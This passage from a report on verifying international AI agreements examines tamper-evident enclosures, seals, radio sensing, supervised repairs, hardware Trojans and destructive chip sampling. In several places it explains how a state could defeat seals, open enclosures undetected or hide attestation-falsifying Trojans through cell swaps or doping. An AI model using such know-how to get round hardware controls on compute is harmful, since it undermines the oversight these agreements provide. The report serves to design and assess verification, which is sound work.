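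His own version uses three separate clusters, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters have different hardware, software and suppliers, and they connect to the outside only through the controlled links. Splitters send the same inputs to all three, and a result leaves only if all three agree.

Unlike a majority vote, this protects each side as long as its own cluster works properly, even if the other two collude. A false "pass" would need the agreement of the verifier's cluster, and a leak hidden in the result would need the agreement of the owner's. However, any cluster can hold up a result. The clusters also have to produce exactly the same answer, which is one reason Cankaya wants AI computations to be exactly repeatable.

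Two projects have tested parts of this idea, though neither involved two hostile states. Cankaya points to TrustGuard, in which a small checking device repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic before letting its output leave. Its developers simulated the system and built the checker on an FPGA, using just 3,543 lines of hardware code. The other project, SAFER PATH, spread a program across many untrusted processors. These were supposed to be of different kinds, but the prototype used 30 identical cores on a single chip, so it did not test whether diversity helps.

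Cankaya also has not settled how each side would install its machines without interference, or how to supply them with electricity when power cables can carry signals. The device that turns the inputs into light before the first splitter has to come from one of the parties too.

It is also unclear how many clusters an agreement would need. If every site had one, the owner's data would never have to leave the site, but secrets could leak from more rooms. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that the parties verify jointly and use for confidential computations, along with narrow-purpose verification hardware in the data centres being checked. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort.

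### What nuclear inspectors have tried

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem since the 1990s. An inspector can confirm that a container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. An information barrier is a sealed system that takes the measurement, analyses it and shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The host fears that the system will store the measurement, while the inspector's concern is that the light will turn green whatever is in the container.

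Cankaya describes two early systems. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect fully, and showed inspectors only whether an item had passed. TRIS used custom electronics built only to analyse a compressed version of the radiation spectrum.

Britain and Norway began working together on warhead verification in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host, and British participants played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The inspectors followed a mock weapon through dismantlement, with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium. The two countries also jointly designed an information barrier. The exercise suggested that inspectors could follow a weapon through dismantlement without learning its secrets. But the two countries were allies, and the exercise involved no real warhead. How each side could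 trust the electronics also remained an open question.

A host will not want inspectors to take home a device that has measured a real warhead, since it may have recorded information about the warhead. The inspectors therefore cannot take apart the unit they relied on. One solution is for the host to supply several identical units. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take another away to examine.

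Suppose the host supplies two units, one of them rigged, and the inspectors choose at random which one to examine. They have a 50% chance of choosing the rigged one. If the host tries this on five separate visits, its chance of escaping detection every time is one in 32, or about 3%. If it rigs both units, the inspectors are certain to examine a rigged one. Random choice makes up for the fact that nobody can examine the unit that is used, but all these figures assume that an examination would reveal the change.

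The same method would work for AI data centres. The verifier could deliver ten taps, and the owner could choose which to install and which to take apart. Cankaya wants the splitters and other optical parts to be easy to swap, so that either side can demand one for laboratory examination at very short notice.

In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University tried to avoid suspicious electronics by building a prototype radiation-measuring system around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. Its designers had no reason to expect it to be used for inspecting warheads, so they are unlikely to have hidden a function in it for that purpose. It also has only about 3,500 transistors, few enough for people to map the whole circuit. The prototype showed that such a processor can handle this kind of measurement, but inspectors would still have to make sure that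 the chip was a genuine old one.

This approach has limited use for AI, because no processor from the 1970s could hash a data centre's traffic or rerun a language model. An H100 has about 23 million times as many transistors as a 6502. Such an old processor could perhaps do a very small job, such as comparing two short results before one of them leaves a trusted cluster.

Cankaya concludes that three decades of nuclear research have failed to produce electronics that both sides trust, apart from extremely minimal chips. He also quotes a review that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. No arms-control treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm real warheads, but that partly reflects politics, since no treaty has required states to present their warheads for this kind of test. The trials give more support to the narrower conclusion that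 the systems closest to being acceptable to both sides did one small job with very simple parts.

### Time, cost and remaining trust

Cross-checking looks better suited to chips that are already in use. Cankaya aims for a system that engineers could build from existing parts and install within weeks or months, but no one has built it yet. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a guarantee processor added to existing machines could be in use within two to four years if it proves easy to integrate. If chipmakers had to build it into new AI chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the older ones in leading AI development.

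Cost doesn't clearly favour either approach. Cankaya thinks the equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, which would be $15 million in the running case. Petrie and Aarne suggest that owners might accept a 1–2% increase in costs ordinarily, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with high-level political support. These figures all describe what owners might tolerate, not what the equipment would cost. Petrie and Aarne also estimate that developing a guarantee processor would take two to four person-years to study existing options and another 10 to 40 to design the circuit.

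The guarantee processor has two advantages that cross-checking cannot easily match. It can be close enough to the AI chip to check the chip's work directly, which a tap at the edge of the building cannot do. It can also stop the chip from running. An agreement that has to prevent violations, not just reveal them, would need something like it.

Even with cross-checking, each state needs processors that it trusts, and a state without advanced chip factories would have to get them from an ally. The verifier's processors would also spend years in the owner's building. Cankaya accepts this and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the equipment for as long as it is in use. He doubts that seals alone could stop a highly capable state, so he would expect a guarantee processor to need guarding too.

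The two approaches can be combined. Cankaya and colleagues say that openly designed chips with transparent supply chains would add protection to their system, although the system does not depend on them. Comparing guarantee processors from several makers is already a form of cross-checking. It would be sensible to start with taps and splitters on existing machines, then add guarantee processors to later generations of chips if examination methods improve. With either approach, inspecting a device at installation is of little value if someone can later open it or reroute its cables without leaving a trace.

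## How would interference with installed equipment be noticed?

An AI chip, a tap or a guarantee processor may spend years in the owner's building after both sides have approved it. The owner could open it, replace a part or run a cable around it. Tamper-evident equipment keeps traces of such interference for an inspector to find. Tamper-responsive equipment senses interference as it happens and erases its secrets or disables itself.

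### What each kind of protection can do

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, as long as the owner could not tamper with many devices unnoticed. The verifier only has to detect cheating, and can then respond. But an owner who has decided to leave the agreement openly will not care about broken seals. If the agreement has to limit what the chips can do in future, the enclosure must disable them before the owner can remove the controls.

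Tamper evidence also reveals interference only when someone inspects the equipment. If inspectors come once a month, an owner who opens the enclosures around 2,000 chips just after a visit could use those chips for up to 1.44 million chip-hours before anyone notices. The owner may also have copied the chips' signing keys, so the verifier could no longer rely on any report those chips had signed since the last clean inspection.

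Erasing a chip's signing key stops the owner from forging reports with it, but the chip can still calculate. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to destroy the chip as well. Engineers could add charged capacitors to existing hardware to send a damaging voltage through the chip. Designers of a new chip could include thousands of tiny one-way switches that permanently disable it. A more experimental option is a reactive material on the chip's surface that burns when triggered. The response can also include an alarm, in which each device would regularly send an "all OK" signal and the verifier would investigate any device that missed one.

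An owner will worry that a rival could set off the destruction remotely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor and out of reach of any outside message. This does not prevent accidental destruction. If each of the 6,250 servers in the running case had one false alarm a year, automatic destruction would eliminate the entire $1.5 billion stock of chips within a year. Even one false alarm per thousand server-years would destroy about 50 chips a year, worth $1.5 million.

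### Seals and cameras

A seal is a closure with a unique identity that is supposed to show whether anyone has opened it, so it doesn't have to be strong. For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has used small metal caps that close over a wire. Its staff record the random markings inside each cap before use. Inspectors later remove the cap and send it to headquarters, where staff compare the markings with the record.

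People who study seals have often found ways to defeat them. Starting in the 1990s, a team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, examined more than 200 kinds of seal and reported that it could defeat them quickly with simple methods. The team also found that many of the weaknesses could be fixed cheaply, often by using or inspecting the seal in a better way. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, concluded in a 2011 study that New Jersey's use of seals on voting machines was ineffective, partly because of how officials applied and checked them. Petrie and Aarne add that some Cold War seals can reportedly be defeated too.

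A seal is also useless if nobody can look at it. Entrust's *Physical Security*, the documentation for a commercial security module, describes a hard epoxy coating on the module's inner part. The coating would show damage, but it doesn't count as tamper-evident because it is inside a sealed case, so the seal on the case has to provide the evidence. A seal deep inside a data-centre server would have the same problem unless inspectors could open the server.

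Cameras can cover the time between visits. Most data centres already have them, but the owner controls the recordings. A verifier would want cameras that authenticate their images, so that the owner could not replace today's pictures with last week's. The owner would want to see everything the cameras record and to keep them pointed away from screens. Cameras facing the doors and the fronts of the racks might satisfy both sides, but they would not show what happens inside a server.

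### Meshes and keys made from the enclosure

A conductive mesh can protect the enclosure. The manufacturer lays a thin electrical track back and forth across its walls, and a circuit inside constantly measures the track's resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge). A hole in the wall breaks or disturbs the track and changes the measurement. Other sensors can watch for unusual temperatures, radiation or supply voltages. The sensors need a battery, because otherwise the owner could disable them by switching off the power before opening the enclosure.

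A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from the mesh itself. No two meshes are exactly alike, because manufacturing leaves small, uncontrollable irregularities. In a simplified version, the device compares the capacitance of 128 pairs of tracks and writes 1 if the first track of a pair has the higher value and 0 if it has the lower. The resulting 128 bits serve as the key. Real designs include error correction, since a change in temperature can flip a close comparison. The device measures the mesh and recomputes the key each time it needs it, instead of storing it. If someone damages the mesh, the measurements change and the key is lost, so the chip can no longer sign reports or decrypt its data.

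This works without a battery, but Petrie and Aarne note that working out the key may take seconds. Some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure may also need active sensors. They add that the key has to pass through ordinary circuits when the device uses it, and a skilled attacker might read it there unless reaching those circuits destroys the mesh first.

Losing the key stops the chip only if the key protects something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware. An owner who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from an employee of the chip's maker, could use it on every opened chip. A PUF is therefore better at protecting evidence than at preventing misuse by a state.

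### What the highest certification covers

FIPS 140, the American government standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys, has four levels of security. *Anti-Tamper Radio*, a 2021 study by Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, explains that from level 3 upwards a device must detect physical attacks and erase its secrets. One level 3 device, which Amazon uses to manage customers' keys, has a metal case and a switch that detects removal of the cover. Level 4 requires a complete protective envelope that is very likely to detect penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

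In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices certified at level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Staat and colleagues also knew of no successful attack on the best current security modules, but they cited researchers who had defeated the protection of two card-payment terminals. The lack of public breaks is only weak evidence of security against a state, because manufacturers keep their designs secret and a state that succeeded would have no reason to announce it.

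A level 4 certificate also covers a different task from the one in a data centre. It shows that a device detected intrusion and erased its secrets in time during tests, but not that it would stop working afterwards or withstand a state with many samples to practise on. IBM's level 4 device is a plug-in card that handles keys, and it produces far less heat than an AI chip.

### Trials of radio sensing

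Radio waves could protect a whole server without a mesh. One antenna inside a metal case sends a signal, which bounces off the components before another antenna picks it up. Moving a component or inserting an object changes the received signal. Staat and colleagues measured this at 500 frequencies. If the signal's strength at one frequency was *a* at installation and is *b* now, the difference is

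d = 1 − 2ab ÷ (a² + b²).

*d* is 0 if nothing has changed and 0.2 if the signal has fallen to half its original strength. The system averages *d* over the frequencies and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a set threshold.

For ten days, the researchers ran a server with a varying workload while a robot repeatedly lowered a 1 mm thick needle 40 mm into the case. With a laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. With radio chips costing under $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions. The system raised no false alarms, but only because the researchers set the threshold just above the highest normal reading in the same test. The 117 positions were also in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The trial used only metal needles. It also kept the measuring equipment outside the case, while a real system would have to protect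 that equipment too.

Fans are a more serious problem. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, used a needle 0.3 mm thick to test tamper detection on a desktop computer. They used a much narrower frequency band because radio regulations may not allow the original wide one. They also installed a panel of 64 small reflectors and adjusted it to reduce the fan's effect on the signal.

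| Conditions | Normal readings that set off an alarm | Needle insertions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, panel adjusted, threshold set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, panel adjusted, threshold set with fan on | 0% | 23% |

The panel clearly helped, but a 2.4% false-alarm rate would still be far too high for continuous use. At one reading a second, each machine would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day unless the system combined readings before reacting. Missing about a fifth of the insertions matters less for verification, because a fine needle is hard to detect and an owner would have to open many machines.

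Shaygan Tabar and colleagues also simulated an intruder who knew enough about the machine to mask the change in the signal. By randomly changing the panel's settings and keeping them secret, they reduced the share of missed insertions to below 10% in the best conditions. Staat and colleagues argued that an intruder gains nothing from jamming the radio, because this also sets off the alarm. That is true of a thief, but a rival who wanted to destroy the owner's chips might want to set off the alarm.

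### Heat and the choice of boundary

NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 W, so a rack of 72 would produce about 86 kW. An enclosure has to let this heat out without letting tools in. If the enclosure's wall runs between the chip and the cooling plate, the wall must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooling plate is inside the enclosure, air or liquid has to pass through the wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

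The enclosure could surround anything from a single chip to the whole data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but they are more likely to contain something that needs repair. The table assumes, for illustration, that 2% of chips need manual repair each year and that each covert opening has a 1% chance of leaving a trace that inspectors find.

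| Boundary | Enclosures for 50,000 chips | Chance that no chip inside needs repair in a year | Openings needed to reach 2,000 chips | Chance that inspectors notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 50,000 | 98% | 2,000 | Almost 100% |
| Server of 8 chips | 6,250 | 85% | 250 | 92% |
| Rack of 72 chips | About 695 | 23% | 28 | 25% |
| Whole hall | 1 | Almost 0% | 1 | 1% |

A laboratory's success against one seal doesn't settle whether seals are useful, because an owner may have to defeat hundreds of them. If opening a server has a 1% chance of leaving a trace, an owner can open one with little risk. To reach 2,000 chips at eight per server, it must open 250 servers, and the chance of leaving no trace on any of them is 0.99^250, or about 8%. The owner also needs the time and staff to do the work in front of cameras and, perhaps, colleagues who might report it.

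The calculation assumes that inspectors check every enclosure and that each opening carries an independent risk of detection. Checking only a sample would lower the chance of detection. Independence would fail if the owner found a method that left no trace, because the same method would work on every server. Combining different protections makes such a method less likely. Petrie and Aarne recommend doing this, for example by putting a protected chip inside a larger enclosure that keeps tools away from it.

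An owner can avoid some repairs by including spare chips. If a sealed rack needed only 68 of its 72 chips, it would have a 98.5% chance of lasting a year without being opened. Over five years, the chance would fall to 17%, so the owner would need more spares. Spares are easier to use in racks where every chip connects through a central switch, as in NVIDIA's 72-chip design, than in Google's grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

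Work on enclosures for AI hardware is at an early stage. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved research problems, and Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Happel to put such enclosures around AI chips. TamperSec is developing enclosures with layers of sensors to protect AI hardware, according to the company's own recruitment post, written by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong. At the security conference BSides Las Vegas in 2025, the developers of a mechanism that destroys an AI chip when a sensor detects tampering described it as effective and ready to deploy.

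The closest certified product may be the ENFORCER R1, which manages cryptographic keys but does not run AI models. *Certificate #3932* from NIST, the American standards agency, describes it as a level 4 enclosure that immediately erases its secrets when someone tampers with it. Its successor, the R2, was awaiting review in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

### Supervising repairs and inspections

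If 2% of the chips need a repair by hand each year, technicians in the running case will carry out about 1,000 repairs, or nearly three a day. Each one gives the owner a legitimate reason to open an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne therefore want rules for access that prevent an owner from disguising tampering as maintenance. A supervised repair might go like this:

1. The owner identifies the faulty machine and explains what needs replacing.
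2. An inspector checks the seal against its record before anyone breaks it.
3. The technician makes the repair while the inspector watches, either in person or through an authenticated camera.
4. The faulty part goes into a sealed store, so that the verifier can examine it later and the owner can be sure that no data leave the site.
5. The two sides close the enclosure, apply a new seal and record its identity along with the new part's serial number.

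A radio system suits this routine better than a mesh because technicians can open the case and record a new reference signal afterwards. But if the owner tampers with the machine before recording the reference, the system will treat the altered machine as normal. The verifier therefore has to witness the recording, just as it has to witness the calibration of a power monitor. For hardened enclosures in general, the American non-profit MITRE's *Physical Enclosure Hardening* recommends controlling access and keeping maintenance records. These records would also show whether one group of machines needed suspiciously frequent repairs.

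*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes routine inspections in which inspectors count the chips, compare their identifiers with the records and look for modifications. It rates the search for modifications as easy if the chips are tamper-evident. That rating may not apply to chips already installed, since they were not designed for such inspections.

The owner also needs protection from the inspectors, who might photograph equipment, overhear staff or leave a device behind. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem through "managed access", which lets the inspected state cover sensitive items but requires it to make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. In a data centre, the owner could escort inspectors, supply their cameras from a jointly checked stock and cover the screens. The inspectors could choose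 which racks to visit at short notice, leaving the owner little time to repair a broken seal.

### Can equipment be left unattended?

Petrie and Aarne judge from the public literature that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that a state could probably do it. They say the attacker's cost for each additional device is hard to estimate, and this cost matters more than whether the attacker can defeat one device. Suppose a state spends $50 million learning how to open an enclosure undetected. If each further opening costs $100, reaching 2,000 separately enclosed chips adds only $200,000. If each costs $20,000 and ruins some of the chips, it adds at least $40 million and requires a much larger operation. Testing a single sample does not reveal the cost of each further opening, so an outside team would have to attack many samples and report how the time, cost and failures changed.

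Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to provide tamper evidence for current data centres would take two to ten person-years, with usable results in one to three years. They treat an enclosure that could resist an open attack by a state as a separate project, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge may be better able to judge whether it is possible. O'Gara and colleagues call for more research on protection against such attackers.

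Cankaya doubts that seals alone would be enough and assumes continuous guarding so as not to rely on them alone. Baker and colleagues also want both parties to physically secure the trusted clusters. They expect that owners could get around chip-based and external monitoring until research makes substantial progress.

Guarding a single hall may be affordable. One post staffed around the clock needs about five people, so ten posts would need 50. At an illustrative $150,000 per person, they would cost $7.5 million a year, or 0.5% of the price of the chips. Politics may be a bigger obstacle, because a state would have to accept a rival's personnel at one of its most sensitive sites for years. Guarding only the trusted cluster would be easier, but then only seals, enclosures and occasional visits would protect the AI chips.

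Guards also cannot stop a state from expelling them. Their expulsion would alert the verifier at once, which may be enough if the other side has time to respond. If a few weeks of unrestricted computing could do decisive harm, the agreement would also need enclosures that disable the chips inside if opened. No public test has yet shown that such enclosures would work against a state.

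## What does taking chips apart show, and how many must be sampled?

A seal or an enclosure can show that nobody has opened a machine since the last inspection, but not that the chips inside were unaltered when they arrived. Inspectors have to examine the circuits to check that, and the best-developed methods destroy the chip. They therefore take apart a randomly chosen sample (destructive sampling) and draw a conclusion about the rest. How far they can trust the conclusion depends on how many chips they take apart and whether they would recognise an altered chip under the microscope.

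### Hidden changes to circuits

A hardware Trojan, hidden in a chip's circuits during design or manufacture, could disable the chip on command, leak secret keys or falsify the chip's attestation reports. If the owner in the running case had a factory's help, it might want Trojans that falsify these reports in 2,000 of its 50,000 chips.

Most companies that design chips do not own factories. They send a factory a layout file, which gives the shape and position of everything in every layer of the chip. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out that one person with access to the file could change it without the rest of the factory taking part.

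Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-made Trojan, because it can stay inactive until the chip receives a particular signal. If the signal is one specific 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

### Comparing a chip with its claimed design

A full inspection would go like this:

1. The two sides choose a chip at random and watch while a technician removes it from its machine.
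2. A laboratory strips off the packaging and removes the chip's layers one at a time (delayering). Modern chips have up to 100 layers.
3. The laboratory images each layer with a scanning electron microscope, which can show details far too small to see with visible light.
4. Software joins the images together, lines them up with the claimed layout and looks for differences.
5. Engineers work out from the layout which transistors form which logic gates and how the gates connect. They compare the result with the claimed circuit.
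6. Reviewers study the claimed circuit for functions that should not be there.

Baker and colleagues note that the semiconductor industry already has methods for the middle steps, which it uses to investigate faults and settle intellectual property disputes.

A match in step 4 shows that the factory followed the layout file. If the designer put a hidden function in that file, every chip will still match. Comparing chips with one another has the same weakness, since they may all contain the same Trojan. Step 5 would catch a designer who disclosed an honest circuit but drew a different one in the layout. A designer could also disclose the dishonest circuit, hoping that nobody would notice the extra function among billions of transistors. Only step 6 could catch that.

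The verifier could rerun the design software on the claimed circuit, rather than work backwards from the layout, and check whether it produces the claimed layout. Baker and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of computing, since a modern chip design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. The software may also produce a slightly different layout each time.

A chip can run a malicious program even if its circuits match the design. Attestation cannot check the first program that a chip runs at startup, so Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may also need to delayer and image the memory that stores this program.

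### A test on four generations of chips

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well inspectors can find small changes in real chips. Moos had designed four chips and had them manufactured, so the researchers had both the chips and their layout files. The chips came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) generations of manufacturing, where lower numbers mean smaller features.

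The researchers could not alter finished chips, so a "red team" altered the layout files. A "blue team" then compared the files with images of the chips, without knowing what had changed or where. For the blue team, this was the same as comparing an altered chip with an unaltered file. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* reports that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office took part in the research.

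The changes involved standard cells, the ready-made blocks of a few transistors from which engineers build digital circuits. For each chip, the red team made four changes that looked like cells added where the file showed only filler, and six that looked like one working cell replaced by another. That made 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until it reached the layer of cells, then took thousands of images, 4,225 of which make up the picture of the 65 nm chip.

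| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Time to take the images | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

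The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. It also raised 517 false alarms. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and on the smallest chip a single speck could cover a whole row. The researchers expect a clean room, a microscope designed for imaging chips and better software to improve the results.

These results are encouraging for older chips. But the red team chose the positions at random, whereas a real attacker would choose the changes that were hardest to see. The blue team also imaged only the layer of cells, so it could have missed a Trojan made by rerouting the wires above. Six replaced cells per chip are too few to give a reliable detection rate for any one chip generation.

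AI chips are also much bigger, with an H100 measuring roughly 800 mm². At the blue team's speed on the 28 nm chip, imaging one layer of an H100 would take about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years with one microscope. At the same error rate per square millimetre, inspectors would have to investigate about 300,000 false alarms. Comparing two or more copies of the chip would eliminate many of these, because dust rarely lands in the same place on different copies.

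### Different cells that look the same

Puschner and colleagues could not tell whether they had missed the three changes because of poor images or because the cells looked too similar. Dorschel and colleagues returned to the same images in 2026 to find out. They described each type of cell by the positions of its vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. They removed most of the noise by combining images of up to 50 copies of each cell. They then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but did different jobs, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the dots match exactly.

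Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was 0.35 to 0.37 for the three older generations and 0.50 for 28 nm. The 28 nm chip had five pairs with a score of 1, the 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one each, and the 65 nm chip had none. In most of these pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs. Swapping one for the other changes what the circuit does but leaves the picture unchanged, so better images of the same kind would not reveal the swap.

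The researchers tested the effect of swapping cells in the design of a small processor, which they did not manufacture. Swapping two or three was enough to make the processor treat every program as fully privileged, which would defeat secure boot.

Dorschel and colleagues also used their method to repeat the original test. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the software mistook bright spots in the images for vias. The older method did well on the 65 nm images, and the researchers recommend using the two together. The new analysis ran on a laptop and took about a day for the 28 nm chip, plus two to four hours of manual checking.

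A designer can avoid the problem by not using the cells that look alike. When Dorschel and colleagues left nine types of cell out of their 28 nm design, the area grew by only 0.013% and the power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. They also want factories to ensure that no two types of cell have the same pattern of vias. Both remedies work only for future chips, not for the 50,000 already in the hall.

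The smallest features in either study are 28 nm, several generations behind leading AI chips. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even harder to distinguish as features shrink, although they had only one 28 nm chip to base this on. Neither study shows that inspectors could find a Trojan in a current AI chip.

### Changes made by doping alone

Cankaya's example of a Trojan that is nearly impossible to find changes only the silicon's doping, the added elements that control how it conducts electricity. Becker (2013) introduced the idea with a logic gate that looks normal but always gives the same output. In one of his examples, changing the doping of a random-number generator could leave only 32 unpredictable bits in each 128-bit key, so an attacker who knew about the change could try every possible key in seconds.

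In 2014, however, Takeshi Sugawara and others reported in *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits* that they had made such doping changes visible with an electron microscope. They used passive voltage contrast, which engineers already used to find faults. Areas with different doping charge differently under the microscope's beam, so some look brighter than others. *CRESS* (2026), which rates the dangers of several hardware attacks, still lists this technique as the way to observe doping Trojans on delayered chips.

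However, Sugawara and his colleagues tested a chip made for the purpose, so they did not have to search a large commercial chip for a few altered transistors. Dorschel and colleagues expect that taking such images evenly across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. According to *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019), passive voltage contrast can reveal doping changes at the two ends of a transistor, but changes to the channel between them require a more expensive method. An inspector who finds nothing therefore has to report which kinds of change the laboratory could have detected.

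### Inspection that leaves the chip intact

A non-destructive method would let inspectors examine the same chips that the owner goes on to use. X-rays come closest to the quality of destructive inspection, because they can produce a three-dimensional picture of a chip's wiring. But the sharpest X-ray methods need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building. *ZTEE*, an article by the cryptocurrency research organisation Flashbots on checking the supply chain of secure processors, sets X-rays aside because they would be too hard to use on large numbers of chips.

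Infrared imaging is much cheaper. Infrared light passes through silicon but not metal, so a camera behind the chip can show where transistors are densely packed and where there are none. The hardware designer Andrew Huang developed this into a method called IRIS. The pictures are too coarse to show individual transistors or the upper layers of wiring, so IRIS can find only large additions. Flashbots argues that this may still be useful. A trigger that responds to one particular 64-bit number needs more than 100 logic gates, or over 400 transistors, which might be enough to show up. IRIS would not detect a Trojan made by changing the doping or swapping a few cells.

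Infrared inspection also needs a clear view of the back of the chip, so it does not work through a protective mesh or coating. Inspectors would have to examine the chip before the protection is added, and later inspectors could not check the first result.

### The number of chips to take apart

Let *f* be the share of chips that someone has altered, and *p* the chance that inspectors recognise an altered chip when they take it apart. The chance that a randomly chosen chip exposes the cheating is *f* × *p*, so the chance that it does not is 1 − *fp*. If the inspectors take apart *n* chips, the chance that they miss every altered chip is

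(1 − *fp*)^*n*.

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, they need to bring this down to 0.05:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *fp*), rounded up.

When *fp* is small, this comes to about 3 ÷ *fp*. The table gives the result for the running case. It assumes $30,000 per chip, the 2023 H100 price that Baker and colleagues use. At $50,000 per chip, the losses would be two-thirds higher.

| Altered chips among 50,000 | Chance of recognising one | Chips to take apart | Value of the chips lost | Share of the stock |
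|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (4%) | 100% | 74 | $2.2 million | 0.15% |
| 2,000 (4%) | 80% | 93 | $2.8 million | 0.19% |
| 500 (1%) | 100% | 299 | $9.0 million | 0.6% |
| 500 (1%) | 80% | 373 | $11.2 million | 0.75% |
| 50 (0.1%) | 100% | 2,995 | $89.9 million | 6.0% |
| 50 (0.1%) | 80% | 3,744 | $112.3 million | 7.5% |

The formula slightly overstates how many chips must be sampled when the sample is a large part of the stock, because inspectors never draw the same chip twice. If 50 chips were altered and inspectors recognized every altered chip they examined, a sample of about 2,900 would be enough.

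A clean sample of 299 means that if 1% or more of the chips had been altered, and the inspectors could recognise every altered chip, they would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that all the chips are unaltered. Fifty altered chips would probably have gone undetected. That may be acceptable for an agreement concerned only with large-scale use, since 50 chips can do little on their own.

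The weakest part of the calculation is *p*. The formula assumes that each altered chip inspectors examine gives them an independent chance of detecting the alteration. That is reasonable if they miss alterations because of dust or a blurred image, but wrong if their method cannot show that type of Trojan. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the laboratory's method can reveal the type of Trojan the owner used. The overall chance of detection then cannot exceed 80%, even if the inspectors take apart all 50,000 chips. Sampling more chips helps inspectors find rare alterations, but detecting Trojans that their method cannot show requires better imaging or better chip designs.

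The number of chips to sample also depends on how the chips were altered. Factories print each layer of a chip through a photomask, a kind of stencil. If someone has changed the mask, every chip printed with it has the same Trojan, so *f* is 100% for that batch. Inspecting two chips would then give a 96% chance of detection at *p* = 80%. To alter only some of the chips, a factory would have to make a second mask and run some of the production separately. Petrie and Aarne see a related advantage in putting their proposed guarantee processor on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip, because it would then be on the same mask and harder for a supplier to leave out of some chips. Large samples are mainly a defence against an owner who swaps or alters chips after delivery, because that owner can keep *f* small.

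The microscopes needed to image the chips are probably a bigger obstacle than the value of the chips destroyed. At the speed of the 2023 experiment, imaging one layer of 74 chips, each 800 mm², would take about 250 microscopes a full year. Flashbots says an advanced electron microscope costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the microscopes would cost far more than the chips. Specialised equipment should be faster than a university laboratory's, but AI chips have finer features and many more layers.

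Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to speed up the work: imaging several samples at once, using many electron beams on each layer, and imaging a different layer from each of many copies of the chip. The last method works well if every copy contains the same Trojan, but badly if altered chips are rare. If a Trojan shows up in only one of 100 layers and inspectors see only one layer of each chip, *p* falls to 1%, and the required sample grows from 74 chips to about 7,500.

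### Inspecting only the security block

Examining only the part of the chip that the verifier relies on would save much more time. If the circuits that store the keys and check the firmware take up 1 mm², imaging one layer of them in 74 chips at the 2023 speed would take one microscope about four months, or ten microscopes less than two weeks.

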